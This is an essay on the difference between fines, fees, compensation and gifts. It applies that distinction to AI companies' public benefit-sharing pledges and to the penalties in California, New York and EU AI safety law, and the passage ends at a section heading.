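# Fines, fees and AI compensation pledges: does paying for a risk buy permission to impose it?

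## What separates a fine, a fee and compensation

Fines, fees and compensation are payments for conduct that harms others or puts them at risk. A fine is a payment the state demands for conduct it forbids, and paying it does not make the conduct allowed. A fee is a charge for conduct that is open to anyone who pays. Compensation makes up for a loss, or for exposure to risk, whether or not the conduct behind it was wrong. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about how deep these differences go, since the payer can lose the same sum in all three cases. Several companies that build artificial intelligence have now made benefit-sharing pledges, which are promises to give part of their shares, profits or founders' wealth to the public or to charity, while some of their own leaders call the technology a danger to humanity. Whether such a pledge could make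 it any more permissible to impose that danger depends partly on what kind of payment it is.

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the political philosopher Michael Sandel illustrates the difference between a fine and a fee with a hiker. Suppose the fine for littering in the Grand Canyon is $100, and a wealthy hiker decides that this is a reasonable price for throwing his empty beer cans into the canyon instead of carrying them out. Sandel expects most people to think the hiker has still done something wrong even if he pays, partly because of the cost of collecting the cans, but also because he has treated a fine as a fee. Littering in a national park is a federal offence that can carry up to six months in jail, so the $100 would not buy permission to litter.

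A gift belongs in the comparison too, because money can reach the public without any charge or debt behind it.

| Payment | What it implies about the payer's conduct | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | The payer broke a rule | A ticket for throwing cans into the canyon |
| Fee | The payer did something open to anyone who pays | The charge for a campsite |
| Compensation | Someone else bore a loss or a risk, and the payer may or may not have done wrong | A careless driver pays for the car he wrecked; a government pays for the house it takes to build a road |
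| Gift | Nothing | A donation to the park |

Compensation is harder to interpret than a fine or a fee because the payment doesn't show whether the payer did something wrong. The driver and the government in the table may pay the same amount, calculated in the same way from the value of what the owner lost, even though the driver should have acted differently and the government (let's assume) should not have.

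### Holmes's bad man and Hart's reply

In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, doubted that the name given to a payment mattered much. He advised anyone who wanted to know what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same sum on the same act. Holmes made the same point about private law. Statutes in some states let a mill owner lawfully flood a neighbour's land and pay for the damage, while a person who took someone's property without the right to do so, and could no longer return it, had acted wrongfully. In both cases a jury assessed the fair value, and the taker paid that and no more.

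Holmes wanted lawyers to predict what courts would do without letting moral language confuse them. The bad man is a good guide for that purpose, though Holmes was not recommending his character.

The "bad man" is a worse guide to what rules are for, as H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart accepted that a fine and a tax both direct officials to take money from people, but a fine presupposes that someone broke a rule which the legislature had laid down to guide ordinary citizens. Many citizens want that guidance. Hart's counterpart to the bad man is the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is. If there were a $100 tax on leaving cans in the canyon, the puzzled man would work out whether it was worth paying, whereas a $100 fine would lead him to carry his cans out.

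Hart also conceded that the distinction between a fine and a tax can blur. Legislatures sometimes tax an activity to discourage it, and inflation sometimes makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully and feel it as a mere tax. On his account, the rule behind such a fine has decayed, and people no longer take it seriously as a standard of behaviour.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965) that when the state punishes, it inflicts a loss and also expresses resentment and disapproval on the community's behalf. He distinguished punishment from mere penalties, such as parking tickets and penalties in sport, which impose a loss with little or no disapproval. In one of his examples, a military pilot shoots down another country's aircraft over international waters. The other country will demand that the pilot's government punish him,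 because punishment would disown what he did. If the government paid for the aircraft without punishing the pilot, it would compensate for the loss but leave open whether it would do the same again.

Hart distinguishes a fine by the broken rule, and Feinberg by condemnation. The two usually occur together, but a parking ticket is issued for breaking a rule and carries hardly any condemnation. The broken rule matters more to whether money buys permission, because a driver may feel no shame about a parking ticket and still have had no right to park there.

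### Prices and sanctions

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) offers legislators a rule for choosing which kind of payment to use, which the dispute so far does not. Cooter, an economist who teaches law at Berkeley, defined a price as money a person must pay to do what the law permits, and a sanction as a detriment the law attaches to doing what it forbids. A price rises smoothly with the harm, whereas a sanction jumps at the legal limit.

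A made-up example shows why the shape matters. A factory can treat its waste water or discharge it into a river, where each tonne does $100 of harm downstream. The saving from discharging one more tonne starts at $200 and falls by $10 with every tonne, reaching zero at 20 tonnes a day. The best level for the factory and the people downstream combined is 10 tonnes a day, where one more tonne saves the factory $100 and does $100 of harm. Officials could charge $100 a tonne, or set a limit of 10 tonnes a day with a $2,000 sanction for exceeding it.

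| Daily discharge | Payment under the price | Payment under the sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 tonnes | $800 | $0 |
| 10 tonnes | $1,000 | $0 |
| 11 tonnes | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| 20 tonnes | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The factory stops at 10 tonnes under both schemes. It does so under the price because the eleventh tonne would cost more than it saves, and under the sanction because going from 10 tonnes to 20 would save only $500 in total.

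The schemes produce different results when officials make mistakes. If they underestimate the harm and charge $80 a tonne, the factory discharges 12 tonnes. If they set the sanction too low by the same proportion, at $1,600, the factory's discharge doesn't change, because $1,600 is still far more than $500. But if they mistakenly set the limit at 12 tonnes, the factory discharges 12. So people respond closely to the size of a price, but under a sanction they respond to where the limit is set and barely to the sanction's size.

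Cooter's rule is therefore that officials should use a price where they can measure the harm accurately, and a sanction where they know what the right conduct is better than they know the cost of departing from it. A price also doesn't require officials to know anything about the factory. Suppose treatment is costlier at a second factory, so its savings from discharging start at $300 a tonne. At a price of $100 a tonne, it discharges 20 tonnes, which is the right amount for that factory. A uniform 10-tonne limit would make it spend up to $200 a tonne to prevent $100 of harm.

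Sanctions can also fail when they are too small or too rarely enforced. If the sanction is cut to $400, or stays at $2,000 but the factory is caught only one time in five, breaking the limit becomes profitable. The factory then goes straight to 20 tonnes, because it pays nothing more for each tonne past the eleventh. Likewise, once the hiker has decided to pay his $100, a second can costs him nothing more. A sanction that is too small also works badly as a price, because it does not rise with the harm. City Ethics, which writes about ethics rules for local government, says some campaign committees find it worth paying hundreds of thousands of dollars in fines to keep their donors hidden.

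Accident law uses both prices and sanctions. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm however careful he was, so liability works as a price on the activity. Under negligence, he pays nothing if he took due care but the whole loss if he fell slightly short, so his liability jumps as it would under a sanction. Cooter also observed that sanctions commonly rise for deliberate or repeated violations, while prices do not. For example, a car park charges regular customers the same as everyone else.

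### Who sets the price, and who can refuse it

In Cooter's account, officials decide whether the factory may discharge, and the people downstream have no say. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start instead with the person who would bear the harm. They argue that when interests conflict, a state must first decide whose claim to back, such as the polluter's claim to pollute or the neighbour's claim to clean air. They call such a claim an entitlement. Without a decision, the stronger party wins. The state must then decide which of three ways to use to protect the entitlement.

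*Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows all three. People who lived near a cement plant outside Albany, New York, sued over its dust and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000 in total.

Under a **property rule**, the company may take the neighbours' entitlement only at a price they accept. Any household could refuse every offer. It could also hold out for a share of the $45 million, and the last to sign would be best placed to do so.

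Under a **liability rule**, the company may take the entitlement without consent if it pays a price set by a court or another state body. Calabresi and Melamed write that the holder's complaint that he would have demanded more "will not avail him". New York's highest court applied this rule when it ordered the plant to stop but provided that the order would lapse once the company had paid the permanent damages. A resident who would never have sold for that sum could not refuse.

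Under an **inalienability rule**, the holder may not transfer the entitlement. A statute might ban the dust outright, even if the neighbours had agreed to accept it. One reason for such a rule is that a sale can harm people who had no part in it. A household that consents to the dust also consents, in effect, to dust on the house next door.

More than one of the rules can apply to the same object. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a buyer can get a house only with the owner's agreement, the government can take it for public use at an assessed value, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

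Dissenting in *Boomer*, Judge Matthew Jasen accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and compared the damages to a fee for harming the neighbours. His complaint fits the liability rule well, since the same $185,000 looked like compensation to the neighbours and like the cost of a licence to the company. But the word "fee" leaves out that the people who received the money never agreed to anything. A purchased permission, as the term is used here, exists because someone paid for it and comes from someone entitled to grant it. A neighbour who sells under a property rule grants one. Under the liability rule, the court stood in for the neighbours and let the plant run, and Jasen and the majority disagreed about whether it was entitled to do that.

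The framework also explains why the state punishes thieves instead of just charging them for what they take. If a thief owed only the market value of a stolen car, anyone could turn the owner's property rule into a liability rule by taking the car and paying for it. Calabresi and Melamed argue that criminal sanctions add something on top of the car's value to prevent this. Because the extra amount protects the owner's right to refuse a sale, it can't be calculated from what the car is worth, and the law has reason not to set a correct price for theft.

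### How courts tell a tax from a penalty

Courts still argue over whether a payment is a tax or a penalty, as Holmes had noticed them doing. The leading modern American case is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance and made those without it owe a payment with their income tax. Five justices of the Supreme Court held that Congress could impose the payment under its power to tax, although the statute called it a "penalty".

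Chief Justice John Roberts judged the payment for going without insurance by how it worked, not by its label. It could never exceed the price of insurance and would be much lower for most people, so paying it instead of buying insurance could be a sensible financial choice. It applied regardless of a person's state of mind. The tax authority collected it by ordinary means and could not bring criminal charges over it. Going without insurance had no other legal consequence. The government expected about four million people a year to pay, and Roberts did not believe that Congress had meant to make them all lawbreakers.

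He contrasted it with a supposed tax on child labour that the Court struck down in 1922. That law took a tenth of an employer's net income for the year however few children he employed, applied only to employers who knowingly broke its limits, and was enforced partly by the labour department's inspectors. Cooter later identified a sanction by similar features, a jump in the amount owed at the legal limit and a test of what the offender knew.

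Four justices dissented in *NFIB*, and their argument was essentially Hart's. The Act said that people "shall" have insurance and required a payment from those who disobeyed. On this view, a payment for breaking a command is a penalty even if it is small and easy to pay. Both sides accepted that the distinction between a penalty and a tax exists and has consequences, but they disagreed about the evidence for it. The majority relied on what the payment did to people, and the dissent relied on what Congress had told them to do.

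The label also affects tax and insurance, which gives even Holmes's bad man a selfish reason to care about it. An American company can generally deduct fees and compensation from its taxable income, but federal law bars it from deducting fines it pays to a government for breaking the law, with exceptions for restitution and the cost of coming into compliance. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a deductible payment of $100 million costs a profitable company $79 million, while a fine of $100 million costs the full amount. Companies also routinely insure against having to pay compensation. Many legal systems refuse to enforce insurance against criminal fines, and some American states, including New York, also refuse to enforce it against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation in order to punish. If wrongdoers could buy such cover in advance, they would pay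 a premium instead of bearing the punishment.

### Whether modern fines are already prices

In the 2010 article *Fines, Risks and Damages*, the sociologist of law Pat O'Malley argues that these distinctions have largely broken down in practice. Outside the United States, courts dispose of about 70 per cent of criminal cases with a fine, and traffic alone accounts for around 90 per cent of all fines. Most of these follow a fixed tariff, with a set amount for each band of speed over the limit, regardless of the driver's means or excuses. Authorities offer discounts for early payment and charge extra for late payment. Cameras record the offence and computers send out the notice. Virginia renamed some of its driving penalties "fees" and raised them into the thousands of dollars, then repealed them in 2008 after a public outcry.

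Courts also do not ask who provides the money. Parents, employers and spouses can pay a fine, so it is the one criminal penalty that the offender need not bear. Britain once looked for ways to check that the money was the offender's own, but found this too difficult. In civil cases, O'Malley cites an estimate that insurers pay over 95 per cent of damages, and companies pass the premiums on to their customers. Nineteenth-century courts had used damages to discipline careless people, but once liability insurance and compulsory workers' compensation had spread the cost, it hardly mattered who had been careless. O'Malley quotes Jeremy Bentham's description of fines as "licences paid in arrears" and concludes that fines and damages are now literally prices, which regulate how much harmful activity takes place.

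This is a persuasive account of how the money moves, and it should make anyone cautious about assuming that a speeding ticket expresses condemnation. It is weaker on what people are allowed to do. A police officer can stop a speeding driver even if he offers to pay the fine on the spot, but no one can stop a driver for using a toll road once he has paid the toll.

O'Malley's own examples of the limits of money are the best evidence that paying a fine does not buy permission. Governments found that some drivers would pay any number of fines and go on speeding, so they introduced penalty points that add up to the loss of the driving licence. Authorities clamp or tow the cars of people who would happily pay to block a busy road. Inspectors can close a restaurant that keeps paying its hygiene fines but stays dirty. O'Malley treats all this as one more form of risk management, used when the risk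 is too high to price, and he may be right about the motive. But if the early fines had been licences in Bentham's sense, a driver who paid every one and still lost his driving licence would have a grievance. He has none, because each payment settled only that particular case.

Economists have criticised Sandel on different grounds. One of his main examples is a group of Israeli day-care centres where more parents came late after the centres began charging for lateness. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2013), a review of Sandel's book for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Dwight Lee objects that the charge was probably too low. He argues that a charge works when it covers the cost the payer imposes, whatever the charge is called. Lee allows that money can spoil a personal relationship, as it might between parents and day-care staff, but he denies that this applies to pollution,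 where billions of strangers need prices to coordinate them. Sandel (2013), writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, grants that a high enough charge, say $1,000 an hour, would have cut lateness, but maintains that the charge can still change what being late means to the parents.

Both can be right because they are answering different questions. Lee asks how to get the efficient amount of lateness, which any large enough payment will achieve. Sandel asks whether parents who have paid still owe the teachers punctuality. Lee's criticism does have force for conduct that is harmless in small amounts. In December 1997 Sandel argued in the *New York Times* that letting countries buy the right to pollute was like letting people pay to litter. Economists wrote in to disagree, and *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997) also disputed his argument. He later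 gave some ground, noting in his book that everyone emits carbon dioxide by breathing, so emitting it is not wrong in itself and becomes objectionable only in excess. A fee suits such conduct much better than it suits littering.

In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, the philosopher Debra Satz writes that even if selling something reflects a poor way of valuing it, that does not settle whether to allow the sale. Buying a wedding toast is tasteless, but a liberal society lets people do it. Her point also applies to the hiker. His attitude to the canyon may be what offends people, but he lacks permission because the park has a rule against littering and nobody with authority over the rule has waived it for him.

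### Four tests of a purchased permission

The four tests below combine these arguments into a working tool for deciding when a payment buys permission. None of the sources contains such a list, and the tests have no authority of their own.

1. **Grant.** The payee may grant the permission. A park can let a campsite. A ranger who collects a littering fine has no power to license littering.
2. **Exchange.** The payer gives the money in return for the permission, and the payee takes it on those terms.
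3. **Settlement.** Paying settles the matter. The payer keeps no offence on his record and has no remaining duty to stop or apologise.
4. **Repetition.** The payer may do the same thing again at the same price.

Repetition is the least precise of the four, because ordinary prices rise for many reasons and a park might let a campsite once and then close it. The test is whether the price rises, or the offer is withdrawn, because the person has done it before, as happens with penalty points but not with campsite fees.

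| Payment | Grant | Exchange | Settlement | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campsite fee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health insurance payment, as the *NFIB* majority read it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hiker's fine | No | No | Only that case | No |
| Damages in *Boomer* | Yes, each for their own land | No | Yes | Yes |
| The careless driver's compensation | Yes, within limits | No | Only the debt | No |
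| Donation to the park | Depends on the conduct | No | Nothing to settle | No |

The *Boomer* damages come closest to a purchased permission, but they are not one. The neighbours could have sold their consent, and the payment settled the matter for future dust as well as past, but a court imposed the terms on them. If the plant was entitled to carry on, the entitlement must have come from the court's authority, because the neighbours never agreed to it.

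A donation differs from the other payments more than it may appear from the table. A large donor to the park has done something good, and the park's managers might name a trail after him in thanks. If he then throws his cans into the canyon, the ranger should fine him the same $100 as anyone else.

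## What AI companies have pledged, and what the law can make them pay

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes. At the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November 2026, those shares would be worth about $300 billion. The pledge is voluntary, and the company, its founders and its staff still hold nearly all of the shares. California can fine the company at most $1 million for each violation of the state's AI safety law. These fines are for failures of disclosure and reporting, so a company can build a dangerous system without incurring one.

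### Anthropic's fund and its forerunner

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give the public a large share of any extreme profits, meaning roughly those above 1 per cent of world output, which would now be more than $1 trillion a year. The promise would cost a company little, because it would probably never earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected signatories to gain goodwill from the public, their staff and governments, and thought this would help directors justify the promise to shareholders.

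No AI developer is near that threshold. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so it would have owed nothing under a windfall clause. A pledge of shares avoids this problem because shares have value as soon as investors expect profits.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gives job instability caused by AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. None of the shares will pay for lobbying or political giving.

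The dollar value of the pledge moves with the share price. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, puts the 5 per cent at about 847 million shares and gives the offer price of $83 as the baseline, which makes those shares worth $70 billion. At the closing price of $88.91 on Friday 20 November, which Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they were worth $75 billion. A 50 per cent rise from the baseline would take the stock to $124.50 and the original shares to about $105 billion. The board could then choose whether to add shares worth a further $42 billion.

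The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment a year, which would be $3.5 billion on an endowment of $70 billion. An LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic says it chose an LLC for flexibility, and an LLC can make some payments to individuals that a charity cannot. Anthropic gets no immediate tax benefit, since it can claim a deduction only once the donated shares reach a public charity. Until the LLC gives something away, the shares have only moved within Anthropic.

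The listing settled little about the fund. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the securities regulator on 26 October, and stockholders were to vote on the fund after the offering, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*. On 22 November, after the shares had begun trading, Pollard (2026) still described the 5 per cent as something the company plans to dedicate, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic had not yet published full details of who would govern the fund.

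Anthropic's seven co-founders may be able to secure stockholder approval for the fund even if every outside investor objects. A single special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which is enough if the fund goes to an ordinary majority vote.

The extra 2 per cent steps depend on the board, where control is more divided. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors, and stockholders elect three. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust also nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. So the trust could press for a larger fund, but it probably couldn't get one approved against the founders' wishes.

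If the board never adds a share, or the fund holds its shares unused for twenty years, members of the public would have no obvious way to object in court. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, but Delaware law lets only stockholders with a minimum holding sue over that duty. American courts also rarely enforce a promise to give unless the recipient gave something in return or relied on the promise, though they are often more lenient about pledges to named charities. The public gave Anthropic nothing for the 5 per cent, so the pledge is a gift, like the donation to the park, and the public has very little to enforce.

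The co-founders' personal pledge is older and larger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of them would donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Pollard values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Each founder holds roughly 243 million shares, so each would keep stock worth about $4 billion after donating.

Many employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts, at three to one for longer-serving staff. Faisal cites an estimate from the news site TechCrunch of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. Little of this money has been given so far, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

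### OpenAI's proposals and Musk's shares

OpenAI's ideas would cover more companies but commit OpenAI itself to less. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings and could pay the returns directly to people. It did not offer a specific number of its own shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and presents them as a starting point for discussion.

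In July, the *Financial Times* reported a more specific offer, in an article carried by *The Irish Times*. Two people familiar with the talks said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each person in the United States. Under his proposal, other American AI developers would give similar stakes, but it was unclear whether any would agree. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, through which people in Alaska receive a yearly share of the returns on the state's oil money. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Altman also met, has pushed for public ownership of closer to half of each company.

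The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received about 26 per cent of the company when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health and to what it called AI resilience. In 2026 it promised $1 billion to build up its grantmaking. The stake replaced the nonprofit's earlier claim on the profits of a business it had controlled from the start, so it was not a donation to the public.

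Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that the company give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National calculated that giving a share to each of 73 million children would cost about $10.7 billion, or $146 a child. The only other detail Musk gave was that the share would be the first of many.

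| Pledge or proposal | Size | Recipient | Conditions | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) | 5% of shares, about $70bn at the offer price | Not yet chosen | Stockholder approval; the board decides on any increase | Public benefit, for example for workers AI displaces |
| Anthropic co-founders (by January 2026) | 80% of their wealth, about $112bn | Causes they choose | None announced | Philanthropy |
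| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | No figure | Every citizen | Government would have to create it | A share in AI-driven growth |
| OpenAI stake for the US government (talks reported July 2026) | 5%, about $43bn | The public, through the government | Possibly an act of Congress; other developers to join | Sharing the gains of AI |
| OpenAI Foundation (October 2025) | $25bn from its own stake | Grant recipients | The foundation decides | Health and AI resilience |
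| Musk's SpaceX shares (October 2026) | About $10.7bn | American children | No terms published | None given |

### Sharing gains or buying goodwill

The companies say their pledges are meant to share the wealth AI creates and cushion people against disruption, chiefly job loss. Anthropic writes that AI could produce enormous economic value while making many workers' lives less stable. The OpenAI Foundation said in May that it wanted to give people "a stake and a voice" in economic change, in addition to support after others have made the decisions. This goes further than most of the statements because a voice would let people influence the risk as well as share in the proceeds, whereas a dividend or share certificate gives no one a say over whether a company trains its next model.

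None of the companies presents its pledge as payment for exposing people to catastrophic risk. The purposes Anthropic has given for its fund concern the economy, although the company warned in the same season that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that risk factors take up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus still understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI systems mostly as a routine one.

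The form of the pledges fits that account. A fund of AI shares is a reasonable hedge against losing a job to AI, because if AI puts many people out of work while the companies that make it prosper, the fund grows along with the need for it. It would protect people poorly in the disasters those companies' founders warn about, since the shares could become worthless just when people needed compensation. Anthropic's 2 per cent steps strengthen this pattern, because they enlarge the fund only after the company has done well.

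The OpenAI Foundation's spending on AI resilience comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but it pays for prevention and doesn't compensate anyone for bearing the risk that remains. If a chemical company funds a fire station near its plant, the neighbours are safer and may well welcome the station, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to the plant.

Critics doubt the motives behind the pledges. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor" while it kept control and resisted disclosure. Others say AI companies in general use donations to win goodwill from a worried public. In a poll that The National cites, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and in another, 73 per cent of voters opposed data centres in their communities.

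Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, objects on different grounds. She told Boston 25 News that the companies' wealth belongs to the public "in the first place", because the country created it. If she is right, the companies are repaying a debt and calling it a gift, and they should get even less credit for it. But they would owe that debt for the value they received, and it would still have nothing to do with danger.

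Anthropic responds that a public benefit corporation balances commercial and public interests openly. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says the structure lets outsiders see the company's intentions and hold it accountable. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what it did.

Buchanan's attitude seems right, because motive is hard to settle and matters less than the terms. A company can want to help displaced workers and also want goodwill, which O'Keefe and colleagues counted among the reasons to sign a windfall clause. An independent board, a minimum annual payout and a transfer that Anthropic could not reverse would all make the fund harder to use as publicity. Anthropic has said it will publish more on governance in the coming months.

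### Fines measured in minutes of income

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of the most capable AI models. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

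New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set those maximums at $10 million and $30 million and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

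The European Union's AI Act carries heavier penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power in August 2026.

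Anthropic's accounts can be used to work out how long the company takes to bring in these maximums as revenue. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day and $127,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic took to earn it, at its third-quarter rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
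| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, based on 2025 turnover | about $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, based on 2026 turnover | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The last row assumes that revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals revenue in the third. A fine of 3 per cent of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of that year's income, but a fast-growing company pays it out of a later, larger income. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine based on that figure and imposed in 2026 could equal less than a day's income. Under any state law that sets a maximum fine in dollars, including Illinois's SB 315, each $1 million of the maximum adds eight minutes of income.

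Comparing the fines with revenue understates their burden, because most revenue goes on costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, which leaves about $20 million a day in adjusted operating profit. At that rate, the company would earn California's maximum of $1 million per violation in 72 minutes and the larger European fine of $1.5 billion in about 75 days. A prosecutor could also charge several violations at once, though matching the larger European fine would take 1,500 violations at California's maximum.

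The state maximums are still low compared with what a company might gain by breaking the rules. Suppose that completing a required step properly would delay a new model by a week, and the model would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. At the third-quarter margin, the delay would cost about $14 million in operating profit. A company that cared only about money would skip the step and pay the $1 million, much as the factory in Cooter's account exceeds its limit when the sanction is too small. Companies also have other reasons to comply, since a lawsuit by a state attorney general would alarm customers and investors.

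Such a fine would punish concealment and broken promises about safety. In California and New York, a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents has complied, even if the model it releases is dangerous. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before imposing the risk, so paying the fine cannot buy that permission. Paying it would not normally stop people injured by a model from suing under ordinary accident law.

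Protection from those lawsuits would be worth far more to a developer than relief from fines. California's SB 813, as its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Such a defence would shift part of the loss from developers that met a standard to whoever their models harmed. Bills change a good deal before they become law, so the 2025 text doesn't show what a certified developer can rely on now.

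### When a penalty is more than a price

Even a tiny penalty can be more than a price, because of what else the authorities can do. New York's maximum triples after the first violation, so a developer cannot keep breaking the law at the original rate. California's maximum stays at $1 million for repeat violations, which makes it the most price-like of the penalties here. Even so, the second violation is as unlawful as the first, and nothing in the law suggests that paying the penalty buys permission for another violation.

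The EU can do more than escalate fines. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that ignores such a demand. A developer that paid 3 per cent of its turnover and carried on as before could therefore lose the right to sell the model in the EU, just as a speeding driver who pays every fine can lose his licence.

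The Act also lets a developer settle with the Commission without paying. If the developer offers to take specific measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer could not close the case this way by offering more money instead.

These powers matter only if officials use them, and the Commission has had them for only a few months. But a developer that earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe would lose about a week's revenue for every month it was shut out of that market, so a two-month ban would cost it more than the larger European fine in the table. A ban is probably the measure in these laws that a company's finance department would worry about most, and the company could not lift it by paying.

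### The pledges and penalties under the four tests

The table applies the four tests of a purchased permission to the payments above. It tests whether the pledges buy permission to expose the public to a catastrophic AI risk, and whether the penalties buy permission to break the rules.

| Payment | Grant | Exchange | Settlement | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No | No | No | No |
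| Co-founders' 80% | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Disputed | None proposed | No | No |
| OpenAI stake for the US government | Disputed | None reported | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | No | No | No | No |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 penalty | No | No | Only that violation | Partly, since the maximum does not rise |
| New York RAISE Act penalty | No | No | Only that violation | No, the maximum triples |
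| EU fine under Article 101 | No | No | No, the duty to comply remains | No, the Commission can withdraw the model |

Nonprofits and schoolchildren who receive shares have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else, so most of the pledges fail the first test as well as the second. It is harder to say whether a government could accept a stake on the public's behalf and permit the risk in return. But the published terms of the pledges include no request for permission, or for anything else, from the recipients.

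Some of these answers would change if Anthropic's fund required displaced workers to give up any legal claim against the company in return for payment. The payment would then settle the matter for those workers, but it would cover only their own claims over lost jobs.

The tests cover a payment's terms, but a payment can also have political effects outside those terms. OpenAI's reported offer is the clearest example. When the *Financial Times* wrote about it, US officials had recently held up new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some Republicans wanted much tighter regulation. The newspaper reported that a stake could help secure good relations with the administration. It also noted that President Trump had publicly attacked the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, then supported the company after the government took a 10 per cent stake. One case cannot establish that the stake changed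 his mind, but a company hoping for easier treatment would have noticed that his support came after it.

A stake also gives the government a financial interest in the company's success, whether or not anyone intended that. At the July valuation, a safety law that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would reduce the value of the government's stake by more than $4 billion.

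## The view that compensated risk is permitted
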